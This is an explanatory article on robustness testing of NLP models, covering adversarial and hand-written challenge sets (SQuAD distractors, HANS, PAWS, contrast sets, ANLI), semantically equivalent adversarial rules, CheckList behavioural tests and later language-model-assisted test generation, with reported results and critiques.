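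More often, the explanations described strategies that would also help a well-informed student, such as ruling out false statements or working out what the question was. When a model tried to guess the ARC question, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat them as soft evidence. Still, they suggest that a high score without the question doesn't by itself show that a benchmark is flawed.

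Some evidence also suggests that models don't depend on these clues when they can see the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) assembled 820 commonsense questions to detect such dependence and found it in none of the twelve models they tested.

### Distracting sentences in SQuAD passages

Partial-input tests check a dataset for clues, while the hand-written sets test whether models go wrong when a clue is misleading. In an early example, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages, such as the one about Jeff Dean and the Champ Bowl.

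A program wrote the first draft of each sentence. It first changed the question's meaning by replacing some words with their opposites and names or numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then chose a false answer of roughly the right type, in this case Central Park, and combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five workers each corrected the grammar, and three others removed any version that was still ungrammatical or that contradicted the right answer. In the main test, a program tried all the remaining versions on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

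Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but the comparison is unfair to them because the test counts the worst answer across up to five versions of each question, which picks up ordinary slips. Jia and Liang therefore also ran a test that adds one randomly chosen approved sentence. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen models lost 29 on average.

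For four of the models, they also searched for the ten-word sequence that would lower the score most, whether or not it was grammatical. The average F1 fell to 6.7. The sequences they found were gibberish containing many words from the question, which suggests that these models located answers largely by matching words.

These sentences test for undersensitivity, not for whether rewording the question changes the answer.

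### HANS

HANS, the challenge set used in the experiments with 100 copies of BERT, tests for three related shortcuts in natural language inference. In each, a model labels a hypothesis as following from the premise because the hypothesis's words come from the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes how HANS was built.

| The hypothesis consists of | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
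|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

These shortcuts work well on ordinary data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted the MNLI training examples in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in 2,158 of them and does not in only 261. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of them have a negative in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those 133 right by learning a separate rule about negatives, without using word order.

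The researchers wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five in which the hypothesis follows and five in which it does not. They filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, making 30,000 examples in all. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible, as it could with "the book read the student".

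They tested BERT and three older networks, all trained on MNLI. All four were almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it did not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. Unfamiliar sentences alone would not explain such a lopsided result, but reliance on the shortcuts would.

BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. It did better on some other word-overlap examples, scoring 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". The 0% comes from a single fine-tuning run, and 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned later varied widely on subject-object swaps.

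Online workers answered 76% of a sample correctly, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers were about equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so the shortcuts don't explain their mistakes.

HANS mainly tests undersensitivity, which is when a model's answer stays the same even though the meaning has changed. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". An undersensitive model answers "follows" both times.

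### PAWS

A model that decides whether two sentences mean the same thing can take a similar shortcut by ignoring word order. The Quora Question Pairs dataset has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labeled as duplicates or not. Only about 1,000 of these pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on this data therefore does little to teach a model that "flights from New York to Florida" differs from "flights from Florida to New York".

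*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 sentence pairs that use similar words but don't always have the same meaning. A program labelled each word in a sentence by its type, such as adjective or place name, and then rearranged words of the same type. For example, "Can a good person become bad?" was made from "Can a bad person become good?" The program kept a new sentence only if a language model scored it as almost as probable as the original, and about 3% of the candidates passed.

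People then corrected or rejected unnatural sentences, and five raters judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. One excluded pair asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and why 21st-century music is so different from 20th-century music. Three of the five raters thought the meanings differed.

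Most swaps change the meaning. To obtain more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often reorders phrases without changing the meaning. Raters judged 95% of these pairs to be paraphrases.

BERT scored over 90% on the ordinary Quora pairs and 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. BERT seems to have called nearly every pair a paraphrase, which would make it undersensitive to word order. The paraphrases in PAWS also test for oversensitivity, because a model that treated every change in word order as a change in meaning would get them wrong.

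### Contrast sets

HANS and PAWS each target a suspected shortcut, but a dataset may contain others that nobody has thought of. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut. Experts take an ordinary test example and make a few small edits that usually change the correct answer. Because the edits are small, most of the example's accidental clues remain, so a model that relies on one of them will keep its old answer and be wrong.

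In a dataset about the order of events, one sentence reads that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". The experts changed "once" to "before", which reverses the order. In DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, so an edit that makes the answer 3 will expose a model that has learned to answer 2.

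Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. They estimate that an expert can produce about 1,000 examples in a week. The models they tested lost up to 25% of their accuracy on the edited examples. They also reported a measure they call contrast consistency, which counts a group as correct only if the model gets every example in it right. This is a form of strict accuracy, except that the correct answer usually changes between versions. A model that ignores an answer-changing edit gets no credit for the group, so a contrast set mainly measures undersensitivity.

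A contrast set can reveal faults in a model but, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, it can't confirm that there are none. The experts can write only a few of the possible edits, so passing doesn't prove that a model understands the task.

### ANLI

For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), released in 2020, Yixin Nie and colleagues had people write examples while interacting with a model. Each writer received a short passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that matched the label but that the model would misclassify. Other people checked the successful attempts. The researchers ran three rounds, using stronger models after the first.

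A low score on ANLI doesn't show whether a model is oversensitive or undersensitive. Its writers compose new hypotheses instead of editing existing examples, so there is usually no second version of an example on which to compare the model's answers.

Asking crowdworkers to fool a model may discourage the writing habits seen in SNLI's hypotheses. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020), models that saw only the hypothesis scored no better than chance on ANLI. But their training sets were small and came from other collections, so they may not have learned patterns that a model trained on ANLI itself would learn.

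### Later models on the same tests

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They chose pairs of training and test sets that researchers had often used between 2020 and 2022. Fourteen pairs with test data from a different source no longer caused failures. On each, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary held-out examples and lost no more than three points on the other source.

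Several hand-written test sets were still hard. The table shows the best score on each test and the same model's held-out score. The best model can differ from row to row.

| Test | Score on the test | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with a random distracting sentence (F1) | 85.0 | 93.8 |
| HANS, words in any order | 98.9% | 92.1% |
| HANS, unbroken run of words | 70.3% | 92.2% |
| HANS, complete grammatical unit | 71.2% | 92.3% |
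| PAWS, Quora questions | 50.9% | 93.1% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0% | 92.1% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5% | 92.1% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6% | 92.1% |

Models had improved. The best of Jia and Liang's sixteen models scored 56.0 with a random distracting sentence, compared with 85.0 here. At least one model had also mastered the simplest HANS examples. On the other two parts of HANS, always answering "follows" would score 50%, so a score of about 70% means that the shortcuts still caused many errors. About 69% of the Quora pairs in PAWS differ in meaning, so a model that called every pair different would have beaten all the fine-tuned ones.

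The training data seems to account for part of the problem. Gupta and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a newer inference dataset that they considered higher quality. The model's held-out accuracy was only 78.3%, but it did not break down on any part of HANS or on the hard SNLI examples.

To test more basic abilities, Gupta and colleagues used CheckList, a collection of short tests that each target one skill, such as handling negation. All 19 models scored above 89% on Quora's ordinary test, but their overall CheckList scores went as low as 51%. Every model scored 95% or lower on more than half of the 53 CheckList tests, and on seven of them, no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and accuracy on some tests fell by ten points from one model size to the next larger one.

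When prompted with contrast sets, Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on nearly all the datasets involved, had a contrast consistency well below its score on the original examples. It was far more consistent than the 2020 models on some datasets, but its consistency was still low on every dataset except film reviews. Asking it to reason step by step did not help on any dataset.

Contrast consistency, like any form of strict accuracy, falls as groups get larger. If errors were independent, a model that is right on 90% of examples would get every example right in only 66% of four-example groups, so a low figure alone doesn't show that the model relies on a shortcut. Comparing the model with earlier ones on the same groups is fairer. On two of the reading comprehension datasets, BoolQ and DROP, Flan-T5 had better ordinary scores than earlier models, but its consistency did not improve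 as much.

Gupta and colleagues left out proprietary models and those with hundreds of billions of parameters, so their results don't describe the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than the ones they tested.

### What a low score on a hard set means

Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about a model from such scores, especially when the test's writers were trying to make a particular model fail. Suppose that models A and B each answer 95% of ordinary examples correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If a writer keeps only examples that A gets wrong, A will score 0% on the new test and B about 95%, even though they are equally good. Building the test against B would reverse the ranking. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but the score still depends on which model the writers targeted.

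Samuel Bowman and George Dahl made a broader version of this argument in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They agreed that ordinary benchmarks were broken because flawed systems scored too highly on them. But they argued that a test designed to defeat current models guarantees low scores without measuring the ability researchers care about. Such a test can also leave out skills that the task needs but the target model already has. They wanted better-designed benchmarks, with more reliable labels and more examples.

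Gardner and colleagues had already given similar advice for contrast sets: experts should not look at a model's answers while writing edits, because doing so would tailor the set to that model's quirks. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found the adversarial approach appealing because the tests change as models improve and so don't become too easy. But they warned that it may give rare cases too much weight and that writers may focus on a few weaknesses of one model.

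Filtering a dataset against weak models can also make it look harder than it is. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose developers selected wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that received the whole input, then solved it easily.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman argued that researchers reacting against hype often understate what the best systems can do when they report failures. One of his main examples was Jia and Liang's paper, which others kept citing as if its results for 2017 models applied to current ones. He thought such understatement damages researchers' credibility when they warn about present harms and leaves people less prepared for more capable systems.

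Gupta and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They cite Bowman's complaint that researchers still used a small 2018 version of BERT as their baseline, and they recommend dropping tests that newer models pass. They also found that automatic attacks on text models succeed less often than earlier studies had reported. But they argue that robustness is still a concern, because many organisations fine-tune a moderate-sized model for one job, and models of that size still failed several of the old tests.

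## Rewriting rules that find a model's errors automatically

Writing test examples by hand is slow, and most of the hand-written sets test for undersensitivity. Ribeiro and colleagues automated the search for oversensitivity. Their program rewords inputs that a model has answered correctly and turns the rewordings that change the answer into find-and-replace rules, such as the one that doubles a question mark. The program needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose internal workings are secret.

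### Paraphrasing by translation

The program first looks for semantically equivalent adversaries, which are pairs of texts x and x′ that mean the same but for which a model f gives different outputs, so f(x) ≠ f(x′). For example, BiDAF correctly answered "What has been the result of this publicity?" with "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has been" was changed to "What's been", it answered "teacher misconduct", as if the publicity had caused the misconduct.

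The rewordings come from back-translation, or translating a sentence into another language and back. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a write-up of a reading group's discussion, Nie (2019) traces the idea to a 2005 paper based on the premise that two English phrases with the same French translation probably mean the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained networks to translate between English and both Portuguese and French. "Good movie!" becomes "Bom filme!" and "Bon film!", which can come back as "Good film" or "Great movie". The program combines the two routes into p(x′|x), the probability of getting the rewording x′ back from the sentence x. Awkward English tends to get a low probability because translation networks learn to produce fluent sentences.

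These probabilities are not comparable between sentences. The probabilities of everything that one sentence could come back as must add up to 1, so a sentence with many good paraphrases has less for each of them. The program therefore divides by the probability of getting the original sentence back unchanged:

S(x, x′) = min(1, p(x′|x) / p(x|x)).

The conference slides illustrate this with two short texts:

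| Original | Comes back as | p(x′∣x) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| good movie | good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| good movie | good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| good movie | great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Replacing "good" with "great" has a probability of 0.10 in one text and 0.20 in the other, but after the division it scores 0.29 in both.

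The program treats two texts as equivalent if S is at least 0.0008. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this threshold by asking online workers to judge a set of paraphrases and finding the value that best separated the equivalent ones from the rest. The threshold is very permissive, as a paraphrase can be over a thousand times less probable than the original and still pass. In the slides' example, "Movie good" has a probability of 0.001, which gives it a score of about 0.003, so it would count as equivalent to "Good movie".

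### From single errors to rules

A developer could learn little from a long list of individual errors, but a rewriting rule covers many of them at once. The developer can also apply the rule to the training data and retrain the model.

Suppose a model changes its answer when "What color is the tray?" becomes "Which color is the tray?" The smallest rule that describes this edit replaces "What" with "Which", but it would also turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" The program therefore generates longer rules that include neighbouring words, such as "What color" to "Which color". This rule is safe but applies only to questions about color. To generalize it, the program replaces words with their parts of speech, which gives "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN". The new rule also covers "What kind of floor is it?" but does not change "What is he doing?"

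This process produces far more rules than anyone would want to read, so the program selects a small set. It discards any rule that fails to preserve meaning in at least 90% of cases, going by the score S. That removes "What" to "Which". It then looks for rules that change many correct answers without repeating one another. If a person is willing to read B rules, the program tries to find the set R, with at most B rules, that maximises

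Σₓ max_{r∈R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)).

Here r(x) is the text after applying rule r, and SEA is 1 if r(x) is a semantically equivalent adversary of x and 0 otherwise. The sum covers the examples the model originally got right. Because the formula takes only the best rule for each example, an example counts once even if several rules make the model get it wrong.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program builds one greedily, always adding the rule that raises the total most. Suppose all scores are 1, rule A breaks questions 1 to 6, B breaks 1 to 5, and C breaks 7 and 8. The program picks A first, then C rather than B, because A already covers every question B breaks. For a sum of this type, the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible total. A person then reads the selected rules and rejects those that change the meaning.

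### What the rules found

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to BiDAF, to a classifier of film reviews and to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. The table lists some of the rules and the share of correct answers that each one turned into wrong ones.

| Model | Rule | Example | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | ? → ?? | "How long is the Rhine??" | 3% |
| BiDAF | What was → So what was | "So what was Ghandi's work called?" | 2% |
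| BiDAF | What is → What's | "What's the oncorhynchus also called?" | 1% |
| Pictures | What NOUN → Which NOUN | "Which kind of floor is it?" | 3.9% |
| Pictures | Who is → Who's | "Who's holding the baby?" | 3.3% |
| Pictures | color → colour | "What colour is the tray?" | 2.2% |
| Pictures | Where is → Where's | "Where's the jet?" | 2.1% |
| Reviews | is → was | "Ray Charles was legendary" | 4% |
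| Reviews | movie → film | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked" | 2% |

Together, the four rules for the picture model flipped more than 10% of its predictions. The training data probably explains some of these errors. *Visual7W* (2015), which introduced the picture dataset, puts "which" questions in a separate category designed for visual answers. The model's training questions began only with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so a question starting with "Which" was unfamiliar. Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that "colour" caused errors because the data mostly used American spelling.

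The review classifier faced distribution shift even before the reviews were reworded, because it was trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and tested on IMDB sentences. For all three models, the researchers counted flips on the same examples the program used to choose its rules. This probably makes the flip rates somewhat higher than they would be on new examples, especially for rules with few flips.

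### Comparing the program with people

Two user studies compared the program with people on the picture questions and the film reviews. In one, online workers tried to change the model's answer by rewording 100 inputs for each task without changing their meaning. Three workers tried each input, with up to ten attempts each, and saw immediately whether the answer had changed. Other workers then rated how close the best attempt was to the original in meaning. The table shows how often each method changed the answer with a rewording that raters judged equivalent.

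| Method | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the rewording | 34% | 25% |
| The program's highest-scoring rewording | 36% | 26% |
| A person chooses from the program's top five | 45% | 33% |

The program alone did about as well as people, and the two together did better. The score S often didn't rank an equivalent rewording first, but one was often among the top five.

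People and the program also found different errors. On about a third of the inputs, only one of them found an error. The program changed an average of 6.2 characters in picture questions and 9.0 in reviews, while people changed 18.1 and 43.3. For example, people changed "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?", and "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point". Back-translation tends to keep a sentence's structure, so it rarely produces changes like these. A model could therefore pass every rule that the program proposes and still fail when someone rephrases a whole sentence. The translation networks were also inaccurate on long texts, which limited the method to single sentences.

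The other study tested whether experts could write better rules than the program. Its 26 participants were students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. For each task, they had about 15 minutes to write at most ten rules that preserved meaning and caused as many errors as possible, and they could see immediately how many errors each rule caused. They then judged 20 of the program's rules, and the researchers counted no more than the first ten that each expert accepted.

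| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers flipped by the experts' rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers flipped by the accepted program rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers flipped by both together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent judging the program's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The experts' rules added little to the program's. But the program had the advantage of testing its paraphrases on every correctly answered example, while an expert could try only a few ideas in 15 minutes. The times in the table also leave out the program's running time, which can be long. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues needed more than two months to generate rules from 9,999 examples and about a day for 1,000.

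### How often a rule applies

A rule's flip rate over all correctly answered questions depends on how common the words it replaces are. The rate is a × c, where a is the share of those questions to which the rule applies and c is the share of that subset that it flips. A rate of 2% could mean that the rule applies to every question and flips 2% of them, or that it applies to only 2% and flips all of them.

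Nie reports this criticism from the reading group, using the change from "color" to "colour" as an example. If only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", the rule would have flipped the answer to every question it applied to.

The true figure is probably much lower. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) counts about 5,000 color questions among the 42,031 in the dataset's test set, or 12%. If the questions that Ribeiro and colleagues used have a similar share, and the model answered color questions correctly as often as others, then the rule flipped about 2.2/12, or 18%, of the answers it could affect. Doubling the question mark applies to nearly every question, so it flipped close to 3% of the answers it could affect. The spelling change therefore seems to have been about six times as likely to flip the answer to a question it altered,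 even though its rate in the table is lower. The two rates come from different models, however.

Jabri and colleagues also found that their best model answered about 57% of color and shape questions correctly, while a version without access to the picture got 52% right. If the model Ribeiro and colleagues tested was similar, its answers about color depended mostly on the question and the answer options, which may be why an unfamiliar spelling caused so many errors.

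The greedy selection also favours common wording because it adds up errors over all examples. Even a rule that made the model fail on every question containing some rare word would probably never be selected. This suits a developer who has time to fix only a few faults, but a researcher who wants to know which edits a model is most sensitive to needs a and c separately.

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), a tool that Ribeiro helped develop a year later, does separate them. It lets users define a group of examples and see both its size and the model's error rate within it. Wu and colleagues used it to check a common belief that BiDAF is easily distracted by other names of the right type. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, for example, BiDAF gave the composer of an earlier version. The tool found 192 such errors, 5.7% of BiDAF's mistakes, which seems to support the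 belief. But when the passage contained possible distractors and BiDAF chose an answer of the right type, it was exactly right 88% of the time, compared with 68% over all questions.

Wu and colleagues then tested what had caused the 192 errors, using a rule that replaced BiDAF's wrong answer in the passage with the symbol "#". BiDAF then answered correctly in 91 cases, so the distractor had probably caused those errors. In 45 cases it chose the same place in the passage, even though the name there was now "#", and in the other 56 it gave a different wrong answer. The study reports results only for the rewritten examples, so they show the rule's effect where it applied.

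Flip rates also leave out wrong answers that become right when a rule rewrites the question. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in school science questions given to several language models. Each model gave a different answer to about fifty questions, but average accuracy hardly changed.

### Whether the rules preserve meaning

The program uses its own score to judge whether a rule preserves meaning at least 90% of the time, and people often disagreed with that score. The experts accepted an average of 17.32 of the 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.69 of the 20 for picture questions. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", and another deleted "on" after a verb, so that "What are the planes parked on?" became "What are the planes parked?" The score penalised changes to prepositions too little and favoured common words.

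Film reviews allow looser rewording because only the sentiment has to stay the same. At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted the change from "is" to "was", even though it alters the tense. They also accepted a rule that turns "The dialog is atrocious" into "It is atrocious", which is still criticism even though it no longer mentions the dialog.

Thorne and colleagues tested the rules on a task where small changes in wording matter more: deciding whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. They appear to have used the program's rules without first having people reject the bad ones. They checked about 100 rewritten claims from each of three sets of rules. Depending on the set, between 50% and 62.5% were grammatical and still had the right label, compared with 97% of unmodified claims. The set borrowed from the film-review classifier did worst. The rules often changed "a" to "the" or deleted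 "only", which can make a true claim false.

One correction for faulty claims multiplies the share of points that six systems lost by the share of claims that were correct. The systems lost 57.8% of the points on claims produced by the best set of rules and 44.8% on unmodified claims. After the correction, the figures were 36.2% and 43.5%, so the rules scored worse than the unmodified claims. The correction is rough because it assumes that systems lose points equally often on correct and faulty claims, but it shows how misleading the uncorrected figure could be.

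Thorne and colleagues also found that a high score S did not guarantee a sensible sentence. In a separate method that replaced words with synonyms and then back-translated the result, some nonsensical claims with many repeated words scored extremely high. The researchers excluded claims with scores in the top quarter as well as the bottom quarter.

### Using language models to find patterns of error

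Later systems use language models to suggest tests that back-translation would miss. Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced one such system, AdaTest, in 2022. A language model proposes test inputs, a person judges the results, and the model uses the failures to propose more. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) reports that AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version that shows topics in a folder tree, lists suggested topics separately and lets users mark results as "Not sure". In one example, a user tested a sentiment classifier on six sentences about sanitation jobs and found that it wrongly labeled four as negative.

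Even a long search of this kind can miss many errors. Ribeiro and Lundberg had used AdaTest to find and fix errors in a model that detects duplicate questions until new ones became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports that another tool, CoDev, then quickly found about five more kinds of error for each concept they had worked on.

A language model can also describe patterns that no find-and-replace rule could express. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) searches for undersensitivity by collecting pairs of texts that a model treats as the same although their meanings differ, then asking a language model such as GPT-4 what the pairs have in common. This method found 14 patterns in CLIP, a network that many image generators use to process text. For example, CLIP ignores quantifiers, so it barely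 distinguishes a shelf with a few books from a shelf with many. In *Dive into Ambiguity* (2026), language-model agents similarly propose and refine a list of the kinds of rewriting that lead models into factual errors.

Turning examples into exact rules is still difficult, at least for computer code. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could infer a general rule from an example of an edit. GPT-5.4 did best, but its rules were sometimes too specific to apply elsewhere or left out part of the change. Ribeiro and colleagues faced the same problem when choosing between "What color" and "What NOUN".

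Other recent tools skip the search and apply edits chosen in advance by people. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) applied 36 kinds of change to inputs for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. It compares a model's answers before and after each change, so it needs no correct answers. Tran's tool offers 68 edits, including contractions, British spelling and back-translation, all of which appeared in the 2018 study. Fixed definitions make results easier to compare across studies, but a fixed list can find only the weaknesses that its edits trigger.

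These tools still need a way to check whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. Tran used the language model Llama 3.3 to judge this. On average, it rated 67% of rewordings as preserving the meaning when the edits were meant to preserve it, and 15% when the edits were meant to change the content. The test used only six original texts, and some of the model's judgments were unconvincing. For example, it accepted a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France".

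## Behavioural test suites and checks between related answers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that starts from a list of language skills and tests them one by one. A search for rewriting rules, by contrast, finds whichever edits happen to break a particular model. It may never test negation, for example, so a model can do well in the search and still handle "not" incorrectly. CheckList borrows its approach from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code.

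### The CheckList grid

The tester fills in a grid with a row for each capability, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, or who did what to whom, and a column for each of three types of test. The table gives one sentiment analysis test of each type, with the share of cases that Google's commercial system failed.

| Type of test | Example | The system fails if | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
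| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | it doesn't label the text negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | In a tweet about where an airline should fly, "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | its label changes | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | The tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet sent to an airline | its score becomes more positive | 34.6% |

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, similar to a unit test in software. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the answer, so a changed answer indicates oversensitivity. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Some directional tests detect undersensitivity. For example, if two questions about the population of England are duplicates, the model should no longer label them as duplicates after "England"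 is changed to "Turkey" in one of them.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they don't need correct labels. This let Ribeiro and colleagues run them on unlabelled tweets. To ignore trivial changes, they counted a failure only if the model's probability or score moved by more than 0.1.

Most of the minimum functionality cases come from templates. The tool fills the slots in "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with every combination of words from three lists, producing sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Three negations, four verbs and ten things would give 120 sentences. The tester can use a language model to help write the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", the model produces "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative.

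### What the tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment systems sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network, after fine-tuning both on film reviews. BERT's held-out accuracy was 92.7% and RoBERTa's was 94.8%. The table shows failure rates in per cent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
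| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Add a random web address or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

About 18% of the held-out film reviews contain negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly. But it failed 84.8% of the template sentences with the negation at the end. The held-out reviews presumably contain few such sentences, which would explain why BERT's accuracy on them was still high.

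The same networks, fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions, had almost equal held-out accuracy, 91.1% for BERT and 91.3% for RoBERTa. One template pairs a question about a person's life before becoming an agent with a question about their life after. BERT labelled every such pair as duplicates, and RoBERTa labelled none that way. On a similar template, about eating before or after 10pm, BERT was wrong on 98.0% of pairs and RoBERTa on 34.4%. Sentences from one template share a structure, so a failure rate of 100% may reflect a single fault counted hundreds of times, and a similar template can give a very different result.

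Templates can also isolate a bias. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a larger BERT model, trained on SQuAD, on texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked it who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial systems correctly labelled every sentence like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this does not mean that the systems are fair, "just that they are not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

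### Whether CheckList helps testers

The team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment system already tested it on public benchmarks and on its own test sets, including one for negation. In a session of about five hours with CheckList, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. Some of the team's tests covered cases the CheckList researchers had missed, such as the hashtag "#IHateYou". The researchers helped to program the tests, and no comparison team worked without CheckList, so the session doesn't show how much of the result was due to the method.

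A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing BERT on duplicate questions. One third had no guidance, one third had the list of capabilities, and one third had both the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
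| Bugs rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounts for most of the extra bugs people found. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but helped each person find less than one more bug on average. With six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

### Tests written by language models

Larger models fine-tuned since 2020 still fail many CheckList tests, but extending the suites takes a lot of work. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates that writing five to seven templates, covering one or two capabilities, takes a person about an hour. The person also has to suspect a fault before writing a test for it.

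Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, used a language model to write 100,000 sentences and kept the 10,000 on which the model and a sentiment classifier disagreed most. People then searched these for patterns and turned the patterns into test templates. One classifier had 92.4% accuracy on a standard benchmark but only 10% on sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." Because the method selects sentences by disagreement, it cannot find errors that both models make.

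*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test suite that doesn't use templates. Instead, GPT-4o edits real test examples in 17 ways, from misspelling a word to rewriting a sentence in Singaporean English. For classification tasks, four online workers checked whether each edit was fluent and followed the instructions. Workers then chose the right label for the edited text without seeing the original label. For mathematics problems and instruction following, the researchers checked the answers themselves. Each kind of edit has about 100 examples per task.

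The score is the percentage of examples for which a model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the "Pronouns" task, a model decides who a word like "he" refers to, and in the "Names" task it finds and classifies names in a text. The table shows averages over eight models, including BERT and GPT-5, for those two tasks, and over five large language models in the other two columns.

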